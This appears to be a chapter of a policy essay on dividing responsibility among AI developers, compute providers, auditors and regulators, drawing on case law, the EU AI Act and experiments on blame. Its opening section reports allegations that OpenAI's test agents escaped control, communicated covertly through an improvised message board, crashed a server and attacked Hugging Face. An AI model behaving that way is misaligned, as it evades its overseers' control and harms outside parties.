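### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC, over the July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

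The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it broke California's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. It wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

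Bonta's complaint names the Foundation as well as the company, but its opening paragraphs do not suggest that he blames the safety committee. They refer to the two organisations together as "OpenAI", make each accusation against both, and do not mention the committee. A claimant can have other reasons to sue a parent organisation, such as wanting a court order to bind whoever controls the company. Four nonprofits that sued several AI companies the same month also named the Foundation, and the introduction to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) treats the Foundation and the company as one.

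The events before the attack do raise questions for the committee, though they do not answer them. Not For Private Gain's chronology, which draws largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, runs as follows:

- 12 May: agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin communicating through an improvised message board.
- 27 June: staff connect suspicious activity with a test but advise that stopping it "was not required".
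- 4 July: the agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumes testing the models' hacking abilities.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face, having realised this only after Hugging Face had reported the attack.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack. If managers told it nothing, the *Caremark* question is whether the directors had tried in good faith to set up a system for reporting such events to them. If the committee was told and deliberately ignored them, the directors would be in a worse legal position. The committee's powers matter too, because the models attacked Hugging Face during a test. If it could halt only releases, it could not have prevented the attack by using its veto, although it could still have objected. OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee would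 oversee the company's review of the incident, which is uncomfortable if the committee's own role needs reviewing.

### Why regulators seldom pay

A government body that approves a dangerous product is usually immune from claims by the people the product injures. In the United States, nobody can sue the federal government for damages unless Congress has allowed it. Congress allowed many negligence claims in 1946 but made an exception for decisions that involve an official's discretion. The Supreme Court has interpreted discretion here to mean judgements that involve public policy.

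Two US Supreme Court cases show when the government can be sued over a regulator's checks. In 1973 a fire that apparently began in a lavatory killed more than 120 people on a Brazilian airliner near Paris. American regulators had certified that type of aircraft after making only spot checks and leaving most of the checking to the manufacturer. The court held in 1984 that the government was immune because deciding how thoroughly to inspect was a policy choice about how to use limited staff. Four years later it heard the case of a baby who had caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family said that the government had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that its own rules required. The court unanimously let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

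Courts in other countries often reach similar results by holding that the regulator owed the victim no duty. In 1987 the Privy Council, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, rejected a claim by people who had lost their savings in a deposit-taking company that the local regulator had registered. It held that the regulator had to supervise such companies in the public interest but did not owe individual savers a duty of care.

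There are good reasons for this leniency. Taxpayers would have to pay the damages, and courts are badly placed to decide how a regulator should divide its time. Officials already have more reason to fear failing to block a system they should have blocked than blocking one they should have allowed, so liability for only the first mistake would make them block even more. But immunity protects the government only from having to pay. A regulator that approves a system without reading the test results has still failed at the job the public gave it, and legislators or an inspector general can hold it to account.

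The exception gives governments a perverse incentive to avoid writing specific rules. A regulator that commits itself to particular tests can face a lawsuit for skipping one, while a regulator with no written procedure is unlikely to face such a claim. The law can similarly penalise private companies for volunteering to check.

### Government reviewers and hired auditors

The US government's review of new AI models is at the unwritten end of this range. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for examining models before release. Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, complains that the White House planned to keep the framework secret, so a developer would not know which models were covered, what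 counted as passing or how to appeal.

She accepts that some tests have to be classified, but wants the government to publish the capabilities that trigger a review and to give written reasons for its decisions. She also proposes letting developers release a model once the review deadline passes, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop them. This would protect developers from endless reviews, but a missed deadline would count as approval, so the reviewers would need enough staff to finish on time. If the rules required particular tests, they might also give victims their first realistic claim against the government for failing to block a release.

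These reviewers have no formal veto, but the shutdown of Fable 5 showed that the government can apply pressure in other ways. According to a Cato Institute commentary, Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, has indicated that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The commentary objects that no statute or published threshold limits this power, and that nobody has said which agency decides whether a company has kept its commitments. A judge should treat a reviewer whose advice is backed by this kind of threat as having at least part of a veto.

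The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, gives part of the checking to private firms. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to start work before they know what standard to apply.

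An auditor doesn't get a veto just by being hired. If it can only report its findings, it can be at fault for a careless or dishonest report, but not for failing to stop a release.

The auditor's legal exposure depends heavily on the kind of harm. If it carelessly approves a system that physically injures someone, the rule on negligent undertakings may apply. If the same mistake only costs strangers money, American courts are much less willing to hold the auditor liable. In 1931 New York's highest court held that accountants who had approved a company's misleading balance sheet were not liable for mere negligence to a lender who relied on it and lost money. The court reasoned that one mistake could otherwise make them liable to an unlimited number of people for unlimited sums. Courts have since relaxed this rule to varying degrees, but a business that loses a week's income to an AI cyberattack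 would still find it difficult to sue the developer's auditor.

The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland. An auditor that blocks a release may lose the contract, whereas most of the harm from a careless approval falls on strangers. A developer that wanted a strict audit could appoint the auditor for a fixed term and let its safety committee, rather than its managers, decide whether to renew the contract.

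### Does approval let the developer off?

A regulator's approval does not generally relieve a company of responsibility. American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence that a company took reasonable care, but not as proof. In 2000 Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost most of an arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. The federal drug regulator had approved the drug's label, and the manufacturer argued that this approval protected it from her claim that the warning was too weak. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2009 and held that the manufacturer remained responsible for its label.

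Congress can decide otherwise. A year earlier the same court had rejected claims over a balloon catheter that burst during a patient's heart procedure, because the device had passed the regulator's most demanding review and the medical device statute barred states from imposing different requirements on it. The drug statute that applied in Levine's case had no such provision. No comparable statute covers a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, so a developer could present a successful review as evidence of care but could hardly claim immunity. De Mooy expects companies to advertise that their models completed the review, which may help their sales more than their legal defense.

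OpenAI's agreement with California, for example, gave approval without shifting responsibility. Bonta promised not to object to the reorganisation, but he relied on OpenAI's statements about how it would behave and expressly reserved all his rights, and a year later he sued. The agreement also contains no statement that a model is safe because the committee has let it through.

The moral position is similar. A developer's choice is still its own after somebody else approves it, although the approval can reduce its blame for not knowing about a danger. If a small company gives a competent certifier all the information it has about its system, and the certifier finds no problems, the company has better reason to believe the system is safe than if it had relied on its own staff. This is true only if the company was honest with the certifier. PIP hid its silicone from the inspectors, so it could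 not cite their certificates as evidence of good faith.

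## Dividing responsibility along the AI supply chain

When a harmful AI system reaches the public, the developer that built it, the company that rented out the computers and the regulator that approved it can all be to blame. A judge then has to decide how much responsibility each bears. This is hard with three actors and harder with a real AI product, which may contain the work of dozens of companies, many of which have never dealt with one another.

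### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing had the same problem. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also tested the machine badly, left out hardware that would have stopped an overdose, and been slow to believe the hospitals' complaints.

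The usual way of building software makes the problem worse. Programmers divide a large system into modules that each do one job. Someone who uses a module needs to know what goes in and what comes out, but not how it works or how it was made. This keeps large systems manageable, but it also means that people can make a module without knowing what others will do with it. For example, a camera system that detects intruders at a power plant may begin as published academic research, which volunteers turn into free software. A company then adapts the software to the plant's cameras, and the plant's own staff may adapt it again. If the system fails to detect an intruder, each group can say that its own part worked as described.

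Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers to find out how this affects the people who do the work. The engineers came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and all but one were men. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The engineers readily agreed that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that preventing it was a job for someone else in the chain:

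- One engineer who worked far from any final product compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."
- An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation did not think it was his job to correct biased output. He believed the final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use.
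- A technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality software to defence clients was close to the users, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with them so that he didn't have to.

Widder and Nafus did not think the engineers were making excuses. The translation engineer, for example, seemed to regard his statement as a fact about how the work is organised. Many also had little time or authority to do anything else. Some teams passed their ethics paperwork to contractors, and one engineer learned only from a company announcement that his managers had cancelled two large contracts on ethical grounds.

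A few engineers had blocked something anyway, without needing a formal veto. One team disliked a client's request to track the movements of garment workers, who were seen in the client's videos working from six in the morning until nine at night. The team kept giving the project low priority until the client went elsewhere. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system that identifies people.

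One designer knew all of his company's clients and was confident that none was doing harm, but he expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000. This weakens a supplier's defense that it could not have known what its customers were doing, because a company that chooses to grow faster than its ability to check customers has partly caused its own ignorance.

The study can't show how common these attitudes are. Widder and Nafus recruited some participants through their own contacts and finished the study before ChatGPT came out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of recent empirical research, found that studies still paid relatively little attention to supply chains.

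Widder and Nafus suggest three remedies. Companies could keep the modules but attach a record of known flaws that each company adds to before passing the product on. They could strengthen the links between companies, for instance by having customers demand evidence from suppliers and write that demand into contracts. Or they could give up general-purpose modules and build each system together with the people who will use it. The third remedy would prevent the most harm but is hardly possible for a model with hundreds of millions of users. The second is the most useful to a veto holder, because a company that can refuse a deal can also insist on seeing the test results first.

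### How far each company can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, used law and economics rather than interviews to examine how AI services fit together. They concluded that every company has an "accountability horizon", meaning that it knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. The chain can also change from one use to the next, for example when a system that spots a face in a video calls on another company's service to identify it.

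This undermines risk assessment, on which much AI regulation depends. A good assessment requires knowing both how the system was built and how it will be used. The developer usually knows the first and the business applying the system knows the second, so there may be nobody who can do the assessment properly.

Large providers nevertheless keep a lot of power over their customers. According to Cobbe and colleagues, their standard contracts reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim liability for whatever happens through its use. The provider thus gets a veto and tries to avoid the responsibility that might go with it. One answer comes from EU data protection law, where the Court of Justice has held that several companies can be responsible for one chain of data processing, each for the parts it influences, and that what they do matters more than the roles their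 contracts assign them.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looks at the same problem from the side of those harmed. It uses existing datasets and companies' product information to sort participants into six roles: infrastructure suppliers, data suppliers, model suppliers, intermediaries, companies that deal with users, and users. Regulators are not among the six. A victim may want someone to stop the harm, put it right, pay for it or prevent it from happening again. The victim can get any of these remedies only if it is possible and the necessary parties agree to it or can be forced to.

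In their invented example, a hospital uses one company's AI to transcribe doctors' notes and another's to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A third company's system stores the patient records and connects the two. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it worse at some medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis model then receives faulty records and misses high-risk patients. Its maker loses contracts and may never learn why, because it may not know that the transcription company exists.

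Hopkins and colleagues then changed who owns what:

- If one company owns the whole chain, it can find and fix the fault most easily. But it can also hide the cause and blame the hospital, which would struggle to switch to another supplier.
- If one company owns both models but not the records system, the records company can see changes on both sides and may notice the problem.
- If every part belongs to a different company, the hospital can drop the sepsis model. This won't help if the replacement reads the same faulty transcripts.

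Ownership therefore affects how useful a veto is. The hospital in the last case can refuse any supplier, but it doesn't know which one to refuse, so its veto may not stop the harm. The records company controls neither model but could cut the connection between them, so it probably has the most useful veto, provided that someone gives it a reason to examine that connection.

### Whom people blame for a vote

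In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, the economists Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) tested how people divide blame among voters who decide in turn. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of three voters and three receivers. The voters decided by majority how to divide 30 points, each worth three Swiss francs. They could give everyone five points, or take nine each and leave the receivers with one each. They voted one after another, and everyone could see the votes. A receiver chosen at random could then give up one point to take up to seven points from the voters, divided among them however the receiver chose.

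When the unfair division won, the receivers punished the voters as follows:

| What the voter did | Average points taken away |
|---|---|
| Voted for the fair division | 0.15 |
| Voted for the unfair division after it had already won | 0.86 |
| Voted for it while the result was open, without deciding it | 1.72 |
| Cast the vote that decided it | 2.12 |

The deciding voter lost about a quarter more to punishment than others who had chosen the unfair division while their votes could still affect the outcome. The gap was clear only when the deciding vote came last. When the first two voters both chose the unfair division, receivers punished them almost equally. Receivers directed most of the punishment at people who had deliberately voted for the unfair division, whether or not their votes decided the outcome.

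Some voters seem to have expected this. Of the 43 who always chose the unfair division when they cast the deciding last vote, nine voted for the fair one when they went second after an unfair vote. They apparently hoped that the third voter would pass the unfair division and take the blame. On average, second voters in that position earned more by voting for the fair division (7.75 points) than for the unfair one (7.10). A reviewer who privately wants a launch to go ahead has a similar reason to raise a mild objection and leave the final signature to someone else.

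Later results are mixed. *Blame and praise* (Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2025) used groups of five voters and again found extra blame for the deciding vote, but none for voting first. Individuals differed widely. Some barely punished anyone, some targeted the deciding voter, and others went by how each person had voted. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, a thesis accepted in Hamburg in 2023, did not reproduce the extra blame for the deciding voter and found that blame depended instead on how unkind the vote was.

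The finding about going first doesn't transfer to AI developers, because the first voter in the laboratory had the same choice as everyone else, while a developer builds the system and proposes its release. The more reliable lesson is that people blame those who knowingly choose a bad outcome, and may put extra blame on whoever made it final. A regulator that signs last should expect that extra blame, but this doesn't show that the regulator deserves it.

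### A degree is not a share

In the invented case, releasing a harmful system costs $90 million and requires the consent of the developer, the compute provider and the regulator. Two common methods quantify each actor's responsibility, and they measure different things.

In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure an actor's degree of responsibility for an outcome. The degree is 1 ÷ (*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other decisions that would have to change before the actor's own decision could change the outcome. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five of the other voters would have to switch before any one vote made the difference, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1.

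Each of the three actors in the invented case could have stopped the release by refusing, without anything else changing, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees add up to 3, so they can't be shares of the $90 million, because the victims would then collect $270 million.

The Shapley value does produce shares. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, and he and the economist Martin Shubik soon applied it to voting. They imagined committee members voting in a random order until a motion had enough support to pass, when "the member who voted last is given credit for having passed it". Bartling and colleagues took this passage as the starting point for their experiment. An actor's share is the proportion of all possible orders in which it casts the deciding vote. The three actors in the invented case can consent in six orders,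 and each comes last in two of them, so each has a share of one third, or $30 million.

Now suppose that three interchangeable cloud companies are willing to host the system and the developer needs only one. The five actors can consent in 120 orders. A cloud company completes the set of required consents only if the developer and the regulator consent before it and the other two cloud companies consent after it. This happens in four orders, so each cloud company has a share of 4/120, or 3.3%. The developer and the regulator split the remaining 90% equally.

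| Willing clouds | Degree of each cloud | Share of each cloud | Share of the developer, and of the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.3% ($30 million) | 33.3% ($30 million) |
| 2 | 1/2 | 8.3% ($7.5 million) | 41.7% ($37.5 million) |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3.3% ($3 million) | 45% ($40.5 million) |

The developer and the regulator have a degree of 1 in every row.

The degree helps a judge assess the excuse that an actor's refusal alone would have changed nothing. This is true of a cloud provider with a degree of 1/3, as Coleman's index of blocking power also indicates, but false of an actor with a degree of 1, however many others consented. The Shapley value is suited to dividing a bill, because its shares always add up to the whole loss, actors in the same position pay the same, and an actor whose consent never matters pays nothing.

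The Shapley value also gives odd results. With three clouds instead of one, the developer's share rises from $30 million to $40.5 million, although its conduct is the same. A court that applied these shares mechanically would reward the developer for adding more people who must approve the release. If ten parties had to consent, the developer would owe only $9 million.

The answer also depends on which actors one counts. If cloud A hosted the system while B and C stood ready to host it, a judge could leave B and C out because they did nothing. Three actors would remain, and A's share would return to $30 million. Whether A owes $3 million or $30 million depends on how much being replaceable should excuse it, which the formula does not determine.

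Neither number depends on knowledge or fault. If the developer faked its safety tests and deceived the regulator, their degrees and shares of responsibility stay the same. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages an actor's responsibility over the situations it thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A judge can base the calculation on what an actor believed or on what it should have known, and this choice matters more than the arithmetic if the actor avoided learning the facts.

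Bhatia and colleagues describe another measure, which Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher proposed in 2012. It gives each actor a share of responsibility in proportion to how much its decision raised the chance of the outcome. Suppose people thought a release was 20% likely at first, 50% likely once the developer committed itself, 80% likely once the provider agreed, and certain once the regulator signed. The three decisions added 30, 30 and 20 percentage points, so the shares are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. This makes sense for a decision made in stages, but it assigns too little responsibility to a regulator that approves everything. If everyone expected the signature, it added almost nothing to the chance of release, so the regulator would bear almost no responsibility for failing to do its job.

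### The EU AI Act's duties by role

Legislators mostly avoid this arithmetic. The EU's AI Act gives each role in the chain its own duties, and for high-risk systems some of these are duties to block:

- The provider, the Act's name for the developer, must make the system safe enough, test and document it, and correct or withdraw it if it falls short.
- An importer brings a system into the EU from a provider elsewhere. It must check that the provider has assessed and documented the system, and must not sell it if there is good reason to think that it breaks the rules.
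- A distributor is any other company that passes the system on. It must check the label and documents, hold the system back if it has reason to think that it breaks the rules, and make sure that someone fixes or recalls a faulty system it has already supplied.
- A deployer, meaning a business or public body that uses the system, must follow the instructions, supervise the system, and suspend use if it appears dangerous.

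An importer or distributor that fails in these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for smaller companies). It cannot excuse itself by saying a competitor would have sold the system, because its duties do not depend on what competitors do.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, require developers to give technical information to companies that build on their models. This extends the accountability horizon a little.

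The Act has no separate role for compute providers. A cloud company that sells other firms' high-risk systems through its catalogue could count as a distributor, but one that only rents out machines probably does not. The duties to withhold a system cover only high-risk systems, so they would not have required anyone to withhold Fable 5 as a general-purpose model.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft of the Act because a business that used a general AI service for a high-risk purpose would legally become its provider. The business would then have to guarantee the quality of training it had never seen, while the company that did the training would have no obligations. The final version partly meets this objection. The business still becomes the provider, but the original provider must cooperate and hand over the necessary information. This duty does not apply if the original provider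 clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of service may be enough to avoid it.

### Joint liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, rather than the AI Act, provides for compensation to victims. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, unless a later change is substantial enough to make them count as new. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that a court assessing a defect must consider both how people could be expected to use the product and its ability to keep learning after release.

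Several of the directive's rules address harm that involves many companies. The victim can sue the manufacturer of the whole product, the maker of a defective part, or both. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable as well. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company in the EU within a month of the victim's request. When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, and they must settle among themselves how to divide the cost. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or its link to the injury once the victim has shown that the presumed fact is likely. A patient injured through the faulty transcripts would not have to trace the error through every company in the chain.

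The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not a business's lost income or unfair treatment by a hiring system. Regulators and certifiers cannot be sued under it. It is unclear whether a compute provider could be. A digital service counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls how the two fit together. The directive's introduction excludes internet access, and a cloud company would argue that hosting is similar. But a court might disagree, because a model cannot run without hardware.

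Victims who want to sue a veto holder for carelessness must still rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover more companies but bind none of them. They sort a company's connection to a harm into three levels:

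| Connection | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop it and help to put it right |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce what remains, and help to put the harm right |
| Its services are linked to the harm through a business partner | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm |

A company that is merely linked to a harm through a partner does not have to compensate anyone. If it has too little influence over the partner, it should try to gain more, and if that fails, consider ending the relationship. It should weigh how serious the harm is, how much it depends on the partner, and whether leaving would itself hurt people.

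A company that rents computing power to a developer whose system injures people would often be linked to the harm at first, but may later be contributing to it. In 2017 the UN's human rights office considered the similar case of a bank that lends to a harmful project. It wrote that the bank can come to contribute to the harm if it learns of it and fails over time to take reasonable steps. The same change happens to a provider that rents out machines in January and receives a warning about them in March. The scale suits veto holders well because it treats cutting someone off as one way of using influence among others. Its weakness is that nobody can enforce it. From 2029, an EU directive will make part of it law for the largest companies, but the directive does not generally cover what customers do with a service.

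### Contracts that move the loss

Companies also divide responsibility by contract. A contract can exclude or cap one side's liability, or require one side to reimburse the other for payments to third parties. According to Hopkins and colleagues, large model providers can impose non-negotiable terms that leave customers with the losses. Customers seldom have much choice, because switching models can mean rebuilding their product.

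In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed millions of computers. The airline Delta cancelled thousands of flights and estimated its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike answered that its contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. Delta sued anyway, claiming gross negligence, and in 2025 a judge in Georgia let that claim proceed. A liability cap may therefore not protect a company that was grossly negligent.

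A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a stranger whom the system injures can ignore the cap. The new Product Liability Directive also invalidates any term that limits a victim's rights under it. But such clauses still affect who pays in the end. Suppose a court orders a compute provider to pay the $90 million, and the developer had promised to repay any such loss. If the developer has only $15 million, the provider still loses $75 million, so a careful provider would also ask the developer to carry insurance.

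A contract clause that assigns all responsibility to the customer does not make a provider less to blame for ignoring a warning. The clause may even count against the provider, since it suggests that the provider had thought about the danger and shifted the cost to the customer instead of reducing the risk.

### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

The German-American political thinker Hannah Arendt objected to postwar talk of the collective guilt of all Germans, writing that where all are guilty, nobody is. The same objection applies to AI supply chains. If a developer, three cloud providers, a certifier and a regulator share responsibility for a harm, each can treat its part as too small to matter, and the public has no one to hold to account.

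The complaint is justified when responsibility is shared vaguely. Arendt's remedy was to judge people for what they had personally done, and Thompson also wanted to hold individual officials responsible for their own contributions. A finding that "the ecosystem" failed is useless because it identifies no one's conduct. If the finding is instead that a named provider received a warning on 3 March and did not answer it, that provider cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that others were also at fault.

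The complaint also assumes that blame is a fixed quantity, so that more people must mean less for each. The American philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that this is a mistake. If two people together push a man off a cliff, each is fully to blame for the murder. Compensation is a fixed quantity, because the victims should receive $90 million only once. The complaint treats blame like compensation, which is the same mistake as reading three degrees of 1 as three shares.

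The law can keep the two apart by making each liable company owe the victims the full loss and dividing the cost among the companies afterwards. Suppose the victims lost $90 million, a court holds the developer and the compute provider liable, the regulator is immune, and the developer has only $15 million. If each actor owed only its Shapley share of $30 million, the victims would receive $15 million from the developer and $30 million from the provider. Under joint liability, they would receive the full $90 million, with the provider paying $75 million.

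Joint liability is hard on the provider, which pays two and a half times its share because the developer is poor and the regulator cannot be sued. Many American states have restricted joint liability for this reason. But under separate shares, the victims would bear the unpaid losses, and they had no veto. The provider could have asked to see the developer's insurance before renting out the machines. The stronger argument against joint liability is that it may lead rich suppliers to refuse too many safe systems, so it should apply only to suppliers that were themselves at fault or sold a defective product.

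The law could instead make one actor responsible for every harm. The legal review site Jotwell notes that the problem of many hands has already led to calls for strict or enterprise liability, under which a company pays without anyone having to find the individual at fault. This is simple for victims, but if the law holds the wrong company liable, it punishes one that could not have prevented the harm and lets off one that could. Which actor can prevent a harm at the lowest cost also varies from case to case.

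### Contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) propose dividing responsibility for AI that acts without a person approving each step. The regulated business using the AI, such as a bank, would remain the main responsible party, but its suppliers would also bear responsibility according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. They argue that the business may not know the system's risks because suppliers keep what they know confidential, a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when several companies' parts work together. Microsoft paid for the research, although the proposal could increase the responsibility of companies like Microsoft, which supply much of what such businesses use.

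Courts already do something similar when they divide a loss. The *Restatement of Torts* advises American juries to consider how far each party's conduct created the risk, whether the party knew of the risk or was indifferent to it, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. English judges decide what is fair given each party's responsibility for the damage. Reed and colleagues would put more emphasis on control and the ability to prevent harm, which are the main things a veto holder has.

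Suppose the harmful system in the invented case ran for three months. The developer knew the system had failed a safety test and concealed the result. The regulator approved it without asking for the test data. The compute provider had no reason to suspect a problem until the end of the first month, when outside researchers sent it good evidence that the system was dangerous. It ignored the evidence. The system did $30 million of harm before the warning and $60 million afterwards.

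The provider should not share in the first $30 million, because it knew nothing and could not reasonably have found out. If the developer and the regulator split that sum equally and all three split the rest equally, they would each bear $35 million and the provider $20 million. Equal splits are only a starting point. The developer should bear much more than the regulator, because it contributed most, knew most and deceived the others. The regulator could have stopped everything at the start by asking one question. That is a reason for it to bear more than the provider for the first month, but not obviously for the last two, when the provider, not the regulator, had the evidence.

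Two judges could reasonably assign the provider anything from $10 million to $30 million on these facts, because the four criteria have no set weights and often conflict. A chip maker contributes something essential but knows almost nothing about its use, while a safety committee may know a great deal but contribute only its consent. Still, a judge applying the criteria must say which facts justify each share, which the Shapley value does not require.

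Like any rule that depends on what a company knew, the proposal rewards suppliers for learning less. It also rewards them for signing away their right to intervene, so a judge should treat a supplier as still having any power it could reasonably have kept. Under that standard, a cloud company that agreed never to suspend a large customer would still be responsible for the harm that a suspension could have prevented.

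## How to hold and use a veto

A cloud company that keeps its right to suspend a customer still has to decide when to use it, as does a safety committee, certifier or app store that can block a deployment. They should settle the procedure before any warning arrives, because once one does, the customer, the press and their own sales staff will all want an immediate answer. Suppliers have faced this decision in two recent cases. A cloud company withdrew part of its service from a military customer, and two app stores kept offering a chatbot throughout a scandal.

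### Microsoft and the intercepted phone calls

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported claims that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, it disabled some of the cloud and AI services the unit used, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

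Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave employees the company's reasons that day in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company also promises not to read customers' content in this kind of investigation, so the reviewers looked only at its own accounts, internal documents and messages. These records supported parts of the newspaper's story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and kept the review open.

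Microsoft's block may have come too late to affect the surveillance. An extract from *The Guardian* in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reports that the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft still ended its own involvement, which matters even if a competitor took over. The digital rights group EFF had raised similar concerns with Google and Amazon, but neither gave a substantive answer.

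### Grok in two app stores

In early January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children, which spread on Musk's social network X. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to Apple, citing estimates in the *New York Times* that put the number of images in the millions within days. On 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google*. Five days later 28 organisations told Google that Grok was breaking Google's app store rules on sexual content, in UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations* (2026).

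Apple said nothing in public, but it was already using its veto as a threat. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* sets out the steps, which Apple described to the senators in a letter of 30 January:

1. Apple found that both apps broke its guidelines and demanded a plan for moderating content.
2. xAI submitted an update, and Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".
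3. Apple accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again, and warned that it could remove the app.
4. After more exchanges, Apple approved a later version of Grok.

The public learned of this only in April, when NBC News obtained the letter. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that the number of such images on X seemed to have fallen a lot by then, but that NBC found users could still get similar ones by rewording their requests. X replied that it bans such images and monitors for misuse.

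Google's conduct is harder to judge. Ars Technica's *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google's rules* reported that Google had left Grok in its store, rated suitable for teenagers, and declined to say why. Apple's pressure on xAI stayed secret for months, so Google may have been pressing xAI in private too.

### What the veto covers

A veto holder should first write down which decisions need its consent. Training, internal use, a limited trial, a public release and a later update can all do harm, and a developer in a hurry may call a release a trial to avoid a veto. A longer list covers more unexpected cases, but it is less predictable and easier to abuse because it gives a hostile official more pretexts to block.

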